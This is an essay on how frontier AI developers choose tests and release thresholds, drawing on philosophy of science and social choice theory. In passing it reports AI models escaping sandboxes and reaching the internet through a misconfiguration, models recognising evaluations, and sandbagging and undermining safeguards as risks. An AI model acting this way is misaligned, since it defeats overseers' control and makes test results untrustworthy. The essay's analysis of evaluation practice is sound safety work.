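# Choosing Evaluation Criteria and Release Standards for Frontier AI When No Agreed Procedure Settles Them

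## What goes into a frontier AI release decision

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before each release, someone at the company has to judge whether the model is safe enough for the public. The main worry is rare but very large harms. A model might help a novice make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or speed up AI research so much that nobody can keep track of the risks. The person making the judgement relies on evaluations, which are tests or studies meant to show what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as a misuse filter, a limit on access, or monitoring.

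Many of these developers have published a policy on how they go about this, known in the field as a safety framework. It lists the risks the developer tests for and usually describes capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer will apply stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). For the most part, these documents don't set out a procedure in which the developer runs specified tests, compares the scores with set limits, and releases the model if every score is below its limit.

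### From checkpoint to public release

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a convenient example to trace through the release process, and this section also draws on OpenAI's practice for the early stages.

Testing starts during training, on saved versions of the model called checkpoints. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking automatic flags for misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Staff use these flags when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. On 20 September 2026, a model still in training at OpenAI exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet, which it was supposed to be cut off from. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news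 report on the company's own account.

Staff then begin to use the model for their own work. IT之家 reports that OpenAI employees can give a model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure, so the risk rises before anyone outside the company uses the model. Anthropic conducts a separate review before internal deployment, which it describes in its *Risk Report* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "Critical", the higher of two thresholds, needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A company can therefore make much of its decision about a model well before launch.

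Pre-release evaluation comes next, and it mixes tests of three quite different things.

A capability test is meant to find the most a model can do. Getting a model's best performance takes prompting, tools or extra training, which is called elicitation, and a low score after little elicitation is weak evidence. Anthropic has a benchmark in which the model has to rediscover 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them with its safeguards switched off. For a test on running covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, presumably so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

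A test of tendency measures what a model does unprompted. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), and the models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Opus 5.5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of them, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Trying hard to elicit the behaviour makes less sense in this kind of test, since the aim is to learn how often it occurs unprompted. Even so, OpenAI also gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for conditions under which a model misbehaves. This mostly provides evidence that a failure is possible, and little about how often it occurs.

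When testing safeguards, testers assume the model has the capability and measure whether the protections hold. They try to jailbreak the model by writing requests designed to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

These results call for different readings. A high score at finding vulnerabilities is no failure in itself, because a developer may be able to release a very capable model behind good filters. A high rate of sandbox escapes is a different kind of problem, and filters on what users ask for do little about it. (Anthropic published the vulnerability and sandbox figures in November, when it released a successor, so they illustrate the kinds of test and may not have been part of the September decision.)

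The developer uses the results to reach a finding, a formal conclusion about whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic made several findings about Opus 5.5. It treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It found that the model falls short of "CB-2", the ability to stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon of either kind. It also found no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development that it could attribute to AI.

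Anthropic's CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 relied heavily on its earlier judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1. The company reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. But in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, three weeks earlier, the company held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty", so the finding for Opus 5.5 is uncertain too. This matters because ruling out a threshold means showing with stated confidence that a model has not crossed it. Findings can also change as evidence comes in. OpenAI first thought that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and after further evaluations it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did.

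The findings determine the safeguards. Opus 5.5 was released with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. Its cybersecurity safeguards had a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks, which meant blocking some harmless requests. Safeguards can also differ by customer, so a developer approves a model together with a set of safeguards and a group of users. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model in two configurations, a restricted one for general use and a more permissive one for vetted organisations.

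Sign-off is recorded approval by the person or body entitled to give it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on the risk assessment and the deployment plans that follow from it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework containing these rules by August 2026, so the details may have changed.

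The last component is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The card doesn't have to contain the whole argument. For the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), the Opus 5.5 card refers readers to the previous month's Risk Report. Assessment can also continue after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the company's sources of evidence.

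### The four choices

A developer following this sequence has to settle what to test for, which results to believe, how strong the evidence must be, and who decides. Companies have settled these questions differently, and none of the differences looks like a simple mistake.

In December 2025, METR compared which risks developers' frameworks test for. Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, OpenAI's added AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind's also included harmful manipulation and misalignment. A model unusually good at manipulating people could therefore have crossed a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework but not in Meta's, which had no threshold for manipulation.

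It is hard to know which results to believe because scores depend on details of the test. Anthropic has warned that reordering the answer options, or switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, can change a safety result (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Scores also depend on what is measured. If the measure is how often a model refuses questions about self-harm, a model that refuses all of them scores well, even though it gives no support to a person in crisis. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

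Standards for how strong the evidence must be are mostly qualitative so far. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument". OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone would still have to judge when such an argument is good enough.

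The company makes the release decision, and outsiders have only a recent and uncertain part in it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to internal models, data or staff. OpenAI acknowledged that no standards exist for such work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic calls its plans for outside review of its Risk Reports an experiment.

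### Why there is no acceptance test

Anthropic says fairly directly that it has no fixed procedure. In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, the company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold, or on which mitigations safety will require.

Anthropic describes its thresholds in advance but leaves open which tests will show that a model has reached them. One threshold is close to numerical. It is met when AI progress runs at double the earlier rate, with two years' progress in one, for reasons plausibly connected with the automation of research. When Anthropic stopped prespecifying evaluations in 2024, it explained that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or trigger too early, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.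 It therefore asks for a convincing argument instead of a pass mark. It concedes the drawback that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

Some developers do commit to numbers. METR noted that xAI and the coding company Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. A number makes it harder to change the standard quietly, but someone had to choose the benchmark and the cut-off, and no outside authority could have confirmed that they chose correctly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field without stable scientific consensus, in which most AI-specific standards date from the time of narrow, single-purpose systems. In ordinary risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses anything, but for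 frontier AI there is no agreement at that stage.

By comparison, a steel pressure vessel has an agreed test. An inspector fills it with water, raises the pressure to a fixed multiple of the rated maximum (often 1.3 times, so 13 bar for a vessel rated at 10), holds it there, and looks for leaks and deformation. If the vessel holds, it passes, and two competent inspectors will rarely disagree. The test works because engineers know that vessels fail when pressure puts more stress on a wall or weld than the metal can bear. The tested vessel is also the one that goes into service, and steel changes slowly enough for later inspections to catch the wear. The profession agreed on the margin beforehand, so inspectors don't have to debate it at each test.

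Frontier AI has none of these to the same degree. A model could contribute to a catastrophe in many ways, some of them unknown, and OpenAI says it cannot test a model in every environment the model might encounter. Better prompts or new tools can also raise a model's capabilities after testing ends. OpenAI has found that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. As for the margin, Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer between a model and a threshold, but dropped it because the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* attributes the gap in rigour between AI and aviation or nuclear power to a related difficulty, the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

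### How one model can both pass and fail

The choice of criteria matters more because reasonable criteria can disagree about the same result. Opus 5.5 escaped the sandbox in 3.3% of 1,800 scenarios, or about 60 times. That clearly passes a rule that a new model must behave better than the last comparable one, since Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, scored 21%, but it clearly fails a rule that escapes must stay below 1%. Another evaluator might give the result little weight either way because Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox and left escape as the only solution to most of the tasks.

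The choice of baseline can also lead to different verdicts on the same model. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR excerpted, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. In an invented example, novices complete 10% of a set of dangerous laboratory tasks with the tools of 2021, 40% with models that anyone can already download, and 42% with the new model. The new model more than quadruples their success rate compared with 2021, so a finding of High looks right under OpenAI's threshold. Under Meta's, the relevant gain is the two percentage points it adds over the downloadable models, which is hard to call unique.

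The disagreement is over whether to judge a release by total risk or by marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. Supporters of the marginal standard argue that withholding a model that adds little risk would deprive legitimate users and prevent almost no misuse. But the baseline rises with every release. Ten successive models could each pass by adding only two percentage points, and together they would raise the share of the tasks that novices can complete from 40% to 60%.

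## Why no rule settles which tests to trust

Evaluators can disagree about a model because they trust different tests. One may rely on a trial in which volunteers attempt a difficult task with the model's help, and another on a fixed set of questions that any laboratory can rerun in an afternoon. It would be useful to have a rule for such cases, by which evaluators list the qualities of a good test, rate each test on each quality, and combine the ratings. Philosophers of science have spent decades on a similar problem, how to choose between rival scientific theories, and much of what they found also applies to tests.

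### Kuhn's argument about theories

The argument comes from *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (Kuhn, 1977), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. He starts from a premise his critics accept, that scientists share standards for a good theory, and picks out five. A theory should be accurate, meaning its consequences agree with observation. It should be consistent, both internally and with accepted theories in related fields. It should have broad scope, explaining more than the facts it was built for. It should be simple, and it should be fruitful, leading researchers to phenomena they had not noticed.

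His next premise is that each criterion is imprecise. Simplicity, for example, could be measured in two ways when comparing Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy with Ptolemy's older earth-centred system. Predicting where a planet would be at a given time took about the same labour in both. But to explain the broad pattern of a planet's motion, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. An astronomer could reasonably use either measure, and ease of calculation was closer to the daily work.

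The criteria also conflict. The physics of the time explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming that the earth stands still, so consistency favoured Ptolemy, while the number of circles favoured Copernicus. Accuracy could not settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler overhauled it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Accuracy alone can even support rival theories on different points. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had scarcely attempted, but the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do.

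The shared list does not specify how much each criterion should count, so two scientists can accept the same criteria and the same evidence and still choose different theories without either making a mistake.

The philosopher Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that imprecision in criteria is mostly a weighting problem. If "simple" has two meanings, one can split it into two precise criteria and then decide how much each should count. He also distinguishes two meanings of the claim that there is "no algorithm" for choosing theories. Kuhn meant that there are many acceptable algorithms, each with its own weights, and no neutral way to pick one. The claim could also mean that no acceptable algorithm exists, which would be much worse.

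### The same argument for tests

A metacriterion is a standard for judging tests. Evaluators would probably agree on several: a good test is valid (it measures what it is supposed to measure), repeatable, realistic, and current (it covers the models people use today). But like Kuhn's criteria for choosing between scientific theories, these are imprecise and can conflict with one another.

A test can be realistic in some ways but not others. In Anthropic's sandbox test, the models took real actions in a working computing environment, but escape was the only solution, which is rare in ordinary work. An evaluator could judge the realism of the environment and the incentives separately, but would then have to decide which matters more for the risk in question.

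The metacriteria conflict for fairly ordinary reasons. Recruiting for and running a trial with human participants takes time, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results are in. A fixed set of questions makes scores comparable across models, but the longer it stays fixed, the less it may reflect what new models can do.

The analogy isn't perfect. An astronomer could hardly accept both Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's as true, whereas a developer can run several tests on the same model. This makes the problem easier, but budgets are limited, and if a trial and a question set give different answers, someone still has to decide which to believe. Kuhn also thought a scientist could resist a new theory for a lifetime without being unscientific, but a company with a release date cannot leave the question open that long.

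### Standards that need support themselves

Suppose an evaluator trusts a question set because its scores have matched the results of human trials. That is a good reason only if the trials are trustworthy. The evaluator might defend the trials by saying they resemble real misuse, but a critic could then ask how anyone knows which features of real misuse matter. Each answer relies on a further standard that also needs support.

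Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and Roderick Chisholm gave it its best-known modern treatment. To tell good tests from bad ones, we seem to need a correct standard, but to know that the standard is correct, we seem to need to know already which tests are good. Chisholm saw three possible responses: we can start from a general standard and accept whatever it implies about particular cases, start from clear cases and work out the standard from them, or conclude that we can know neither. He preferred to start from cases, but admitted that this assumes what a sceptic would question.

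Starting from cases also seems more practical for AI tests. If a model has already found serious vulnerabilities in real software but scores very low on a cybersecurity test, most evaluators would conclude that something is wrong with the test, without needing a complete theory of validity. Clear cases are much harder to find for catastrophic harms, because few or none have occurred. Evaluators therefore have to rely more on general standards for these harms, even though this is where the standards are hardest to check.

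Kuhn (1962) observed that each side in a deep scientific dispute defends its approach by that approach's own standards. He did not think this circularity made the arguments wrong or useless, since they can still show an outsider what it would be like to work in the new way, but they cannot compel anyone who declines to accept those standards. A developer that defends its tests by its own account of good testing is in the same position. Over time, researchers can use tests to correct standards and standards to correct tests, which philosophers call epistemic iteration, but at any given release the developer still has to rely on some unproved standard.

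### When the criteria form a loop

Counting how many criteria support each test, without weighting the criteria, can go wrong. In an invented example, a developer has three tests of whether a model could help with a dangerous biological task. The first is a human trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. The second is a set of agent tasks in which the model works through long computer-based jobs by itself. The third is a set of expert-level questions. The developer ranks them as follows.

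| | Human trial | Agent tasks | Question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Repeatability | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Currency | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Comparing the three tests two at a time produces a loop with no best test, because each test wins one comparison by two criteria to one. The human trial is better than the agent tasks on realism and repeatability. The agent tasks are better than the question set on realism and currency. The question set is better than the human trial on repeatability and currency.

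The Marquis de Condorcet found this pattern among voters in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). When it occurs among tests, a developer could replace its question set with agent tasks, then the agent tasks with a trial, and then the trial with the original question set, and each replacement would rank higher than the test before it on a majority of criteria. The developer could also get whichever test it wanted by choosing the order of the comparisons. If it compares the agent tasks with the question set and then the winner with the trial, it ends up with the trial. If it first compares the trial with the agent tasks and then the winner with the question set, it ends up with the question set.

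Another counting method gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Here all three tests tie with three points. Adding a fourth candidate, a day of informal probing by staff, can break the tie even though nobody should choose it, because it is worse than the agent tasks on every criterion. For example, it might come third on realism (ahead of the question set), last on repeatability, and second on currency (ahead of the question set and the trial). With four candidates, first place earns three points, second two, third one and last none. The agent tasks then have six points, the trial five, the question set four and the informal probing three.

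These are not just two unlucky methods. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method for combining rankings fails somewhere, if one accepts a few modest conditions. He was concerned with voters, but Okasha noticed that one can treat each criterion as a voter and each theory as a candidate. Put in terms of tests, the conditions on a rule are these:

- It produces an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria turn out to be.
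- If one test is better than another on every criterion, it comes out ahead overall.
- The overall order of two tests depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on any other test.
- No single criterion always gets its way whenever it separates two tests.

The overall ranking must also have no loops, though it may have ties. With three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions. Majority counting fails because it can produce a loop, and awarding points for rank fails the third condition, as the informal probing showed.

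Okasha thinks each condition is reasonable for theories, and each looks reasonable for tests too. If so, the situation is worse than Kuhn thought, because there are no acceptable rules rather than too many.

### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Putting one criterion first and using the others only to break ties would give a rule, but following it can lead to a worse choice. An empiricist might always prefer the theory that fits the data best, but Okasha objects that real data contain errors, so the theory that fits them most closely may have fitted the errors as well. A developer that always put realism first would have a similar problem, because it would have to prefer a slightly more realistic trial of a model from two years ago to a good test of the current one.

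Michael Morreau, another philosopher, instead rejects the first condition, that the rule must handle any combination of rankings. He argues that some criteria are rigid. A theory's simplicity is part of what it is, so if one theory is simpler than another, it could not have been otherwise. A theory's fit with the data could have been different, because other data could have come in. On his view, many of the combinations that Arrow's proof relies on therefore cannot arise, and a rule does not need to handle them. Okasha (2015) sets out this argument and then replies to it in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*.

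This has some force for tests. A fixed question set with automatic scoring will nearly always be more repeatable than a trial with human participants, so a rule hardly needs to cover the reverse. But how current a test is can change with every model release, and so can its realism, as OpenAI found with its test environments. More importantly, ruling out impossible cases helps only if they include the troublesome ones, and the loop in the table doesn't depend on any far-fetched combination. Morreau himself concedes in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013) that versions of Arrow's theorem with a weaker first condition still constrain the choice of theories to some extent.

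Marcoci and Nguyen (2019), in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, argue that the threat disappears if we take seriously what Kuhn wrote about the subjective side of theory choice. Okasha starts with one agreed ranking for each criterion and considers only what follows from those rankings. For Kuhn, scientists also use other information, including their own understanding of ambiguous criteria. Evaluators presumably do too. Two people who mean different things by "realism" would fill in the first row of the table differently, and neither would think the table contained everything they knew. Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, also objects to the set-up, arguing that a more nuanced view of what rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion. These replies show how the choice can still be rational, but they don't supply a rule that everyone has to accept.

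Okasha thinks the most promising reply comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A ranking shows that the trial is more realistic than the agent tasks but not by how much, and it gives no way to compare a gain in realism with a loss in repeatability. Sen showed that Arrow's result depends on this missing information. Measuring each criterion more finely does not avoid the result unless there is also some way to compare across criteria. Comparing percentage changes is enough, provided that each scale has a true zero and no negative values.

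Suppose a developer can measure two qualities of a test. Repeatability is the share of repeat runs that reach the same verdict, and coverage is the share of the steps in a real attack that the test includes. The question set scores 90% and 20%, and the agent tasks score 60% and 60%. One reasonable rule multiplies the two figures:

- question set: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- agent tasks: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

So the agent tasks win. The rule meets Sen's versions of Arrow's conditions on such scores, and changing either measure's units would not change the order. But someone who cares more about repeatability could cube the repeatability score before multiplying. The question set then gets about 0.146 and the agent tasks about 0.130, so the question set wins. This second rule meets the same conditions. In Okasha's words, "we escape Arrow's predicament only to enter Kuhn's", with many acceptable rules and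 no neutral way to choose between them.

In some fields there are arguments for a particular formula. In statistics, the Akaike criterion scores a model by how well it fits the data (the logarithm of its likelihood) and subtracts one for each adjustable parameter. Both quantities are definite numbers, and statisticians have sophisticated arguments for combining them this way. But it is hard to see what the equivalent unit of realism would be. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objected that criteria for theories are only rarely comparable in the way Sen's approach needs. Okasha replied that he had claimed only that they sometimes are.

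Arrow's impossibility theorem is still useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most social choice theorists now treat it more as a guide to trade-offs than as a verdict. The practical lesson for someone designing an evaluation policy is to record more than an order of preference.

### Grades instead of rankings

Grades record a little more information than rankings. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposed using them to escape Arrow's result, and *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026), a working paper, develops the idea with a different rule. In the working paper, scientists grade each theory on each criterion, using one scale such as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor. The grades have an order, but adding or averaging them makes no sense.

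He combines them using Majority Judgment, a rule that social choice theorists developed for ranking wines and political candidates. When the criteria have equal weight, a theory's overall grade is its middle one. If two theories tie, one compares the grades on either side of the middle. The theory with the higher grades there wins, and if neither has higher grades, the one whose grades are closer together wins. In his example, an astronomer around 1600 gives Ptolemy Good, Good and Fair for accuracy, consistency and simplicity, and gives Copernicus Good, Bad and Very Good. Both have a middle grade of Good, so Ptolemy wins because his grades are closer together, but Copernicus wins if simplicity counts double.

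Here are grades for the three AI tests that match the earlier rankings.

| | Human trial | Agent tasks | Question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| Repeatability | Good | Fair | Excellent |
| Currency | Poor | Excellent | Fair |

The middle grade is Good for the trial, Good for the agent tasks and Fair for the question set. The remaining grades break the tie between the first two. The trial has Excellent and Poor, and the agent tasks have Excellent and Fair, so the agent tasks win and there is no longer a loop.

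Now suppose a second evaluator thinks the simulated jobs leave out too much of what makes real laboratory work difficult, and lowers the agent tasks' realism from Good to Fair. The agent tasks' grades are now Excellent, Fair and Fair, so their middle grade is Fair and the trial wins. The ranking on each criterion is the same as before, since the agent tasks still sit between the trial and the question set on realism. Changing one of the nine grades by a single step has changed the winner. Both evaluators use the same rule, but the judgement they would otherwise have used to weigh the criteria now goes into the grades.

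The rule also requires grades to mean the same thing in every row. An Excellent for realism has to be worth as much as an Excellent for repeatability, and rankings don't provide that kind of comparison between criteria. Evaluators can probably agree on rough equivalences, but no measurement settles them.

Boyer-Kassem argues for Majority Judgment specifically. He lists eight conditions, including versions of Arrow's, and shows that infinitely many ways of combining grades satisfy them. He then adds a condition to protect against error and exaggeration. If one theory is ahead overall, inflating the other theory's grade on a criterion where that other theory does better should not help it. No rule can satisfy this condition for every pair of theories, but Majority Judgment is the only rule that satisfies all the conditions if this one applies only to pairs on which the criteria pull in opposite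 directions.

So the rule is unique only for someone who accepts this last condition and the limit on where it applies, and an evaluator might have good reason not to. Majority Judgment resists error partly because it gives little weight to extreme grades, but an extreme grade is sometimes the most important fact about a test. With the second evaluator's grades, the winning trial is Poor on currency, which may mean that it shows very little about the model awaiting release. The evaluator could reject any test with a Poor grade, but in this example that would eliminate both the trial and the question set. Adding up points instead, from four for Excellent down to zero for Poor, would leave the trial and the agent tasks tied at six under the second evaluator's grades.

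A panel of evaluators must also choose whether to combine each member's overall grade for each test or first agree on a panel grade for each criterion. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with three scientists, three criteria and two theories, in which these two procedures produce opposite winners from the same grades. He prefers combining overall grades by default, because members then don't have to understand the criteria in the same way. But the panel then can't explain its decision criterion by criterion, which a developer that has to justify a release might well want to do.

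### Whether the criteria are a free choice

Trusting a test is not a matter of taste, but John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks Kuhn's language encourages people to believe it is. Kuhn wrote that his criteria function "not as rules, which determine choice, but values, which influence it". In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton (2021) objects to the word "values" on two grounds. People usually pursue values for their own sake, whereas scientists want a theory to be consistent or accurate because that helps them get closer to the truth. People can also choose their values fairly freely, and two people with opposed values may agree to differ. But which criteria lead to true theories depends on the world, so a community that sincerely valued reading entrails would still make poor predictions.

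A seminar note from the University of Pittsburgh (2011) objects more bluntly that cult members may also share stable standards, find them vague, weigh them against each other and argue about doctrine at length. Kuhn's account would fit them as well as it fits scientists, so it leaves out what makes science successful.

This seems right about tests, and it matters for how evaluators should argue. Realism is worth having in a test because, and to the extent that, results from realistic conditions predict what happens outside the test. Whether they do is a factual question, and the answer may differ between cybersecurity and biology. If a cheap question set predicted the results of laboratory trials well, an evaluator who dismissed it as artificial would be making an error. (How bad it would be to wrongly clear a dangerous model is a separate, ethical judgement.)

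Still, Norton's objection doesn't imply that an algorithm exists. He holds that there are no universal rules of inductive inference, and that a criterion such as simplicity works only where particular background facts support it. He accuses Kuhn of a false dilemma between supplying an algorithm and explaining nothing, since one can show that a criterion leads towards the truth in some cases without having a formula for all of them. Sankey's *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science* also treats the norms of science as reliable means to truth, and accepts that deciding which norms are relevant and how much each matters takes judgement. For frontier AI, the facts that would settle how much weight to give each criterion are often missing. Nobody can check which test best predicts a catastrophe that has not happened, so evaluators have to argue from related cases, such as smaller incidents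 or easier tasks.

### Choices that can still be wrong

Having no algorithm leaves plenty of room for criticism. Suppose we score the first set of grades from four points for Excellent to zero for Poor. With equal weights, the agent tasks get seven points, the trial six and the question set five. If realism counts double, the trial comes first with ten points, against nine for the agent tasks and five for the question set. If repeatability counts double, the question set comes first with nine, against eight for each of the others. Each of the three tests is best under some reasonable set of weights, which is a small example of the situation Kuhn described.

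Suppose the day of informal probing is graded Fair for realism, Poor for repeatability and Good for currency. The agent tasks are better on all three, so no choice of weights can put the probing first, and a developer that relied on it would be making a mistake by any acceptable rule. If the developer has another reason to prefer it, such as cost or speed, it should add that reason as a criterion and defend it. Okasha makes the same point about theories, arguing that no rational scientist could use a rule that preferred a theory with worse scores on every criterion.

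Other mistakes concern the facts behind the grades. A developer might grade a question set Excellent for repeatability without checking whether reordering the answer options changes the scores. That would be a mistake however much weight the developer gave to repeatability. A developer can also be wrong to move around the loop, replacing one test with another each time a majority of criteria permits it, because it then has no stable view of which test is best.

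A dispute between the two evaluators of the agent tasks would be much narrower than one about which test to trust. They agree on eight of the nine grades and on the rule for combining them. They disagree about whether the simulated jobs leave out something that matters in a real laboratory, and they could begin to investigate that by watching where novices go wrong.

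## Choosing the risks and thresholds to test for

Someone has to decide that help with laboratory work is worth testing for before evaluators can argue about whether a simulated laboratory job is realistic. Developers make this choice by working backwards from a harm they fear to something they can measure, and they lose some information at each step.

### From a feared harm to a test

Biological weapons are a useful example because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers most of the steps. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The next step is a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm and how. In this case, the actor is a non-state group whose members have only basic technical training, and OpenAI divides the process into five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release.

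The developer then asks which ability in a model would open that route. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes this as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. The developer writes the ability down as a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold, for example, is the ability to give novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats. Finally, evaluators choose a measurable proxy for the threshold. OpenAI uses automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance at which the model may have crossed the actual threshold. Some of its biology tests cover troubleshooting laboratory processes.

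Counting harm in deaths and dollars leaves out other kinds of damage, such as a rigged election. The threat model covers only routes that somebody thought of, and a test designed around novices is weak evidence of how much the model would help a well-funded team, which needs different help. Measuring only the model's ability excludes everything outside the model, including how many people want such a weapon and how quickly health authorities would respond. The wording is also vague, since "meaningful" could describe a gain of five percentage points or fifty.

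An evaluator who averages results across the stages of building a weapon can overestimate the risk and then miss a large increase in it. Suppose novices using a model succeed at each of the first four stages 90% of the time and at the fifth 5% of the time. The average is 73%, which looks alarming. But the novices have to complete all five stages, and if the stages are independent, their chance of doing so is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3%. Now suppose a new model raises success at the fifth stage to 50% and changes nothing else. The average rises from 73% to 82%, while the chance of completing the weapon rises tenfold, to about 33%.

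### How three developers choose

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk from it meets five conditions. The risk must be:

- plausible, with an identifiable causal route to severe harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe, by the standard above;
- net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021;
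- instantaneous or irremediable, so that the harm is felt at once or nobody can stop it once it has begun.

OpenAI judges that biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five conditions. Unlike the other four, measurability depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. A risk could meet the other four and still fail because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

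OpenAI puts some of the capabilities that fall short into "research categories". These include acting autonomously over long periods, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. These categories still have some practical effect. If a model has reached High in a tracked category and can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that those safeguards work despite that ability.

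Each tracked category has two thresholds. High means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical means that it creates a new route without precedent. In cybersecurity, a model that automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets is High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems.

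The category also affects which safeguards OpenAI requires. Among the High thresholds, only the one for cybersecurity requires protection against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use. If OpenAI sets that threshold too high, this protection may also come late. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old one but expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

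These rules come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, which appears to be the latest published version. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May 2026. Constantin reported that the company was rewriting it by August, but OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its choices in a table, with a threshold in one column and the safeguards it calls for in the others. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Its version 3.1 was the latest that Google DeepMind listed in July 2026. The three companies word comparable thresholds quite differently:

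| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | High: helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work on a threat without people | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use such weapons; separately, replaces the scarce experts needed for new ones | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
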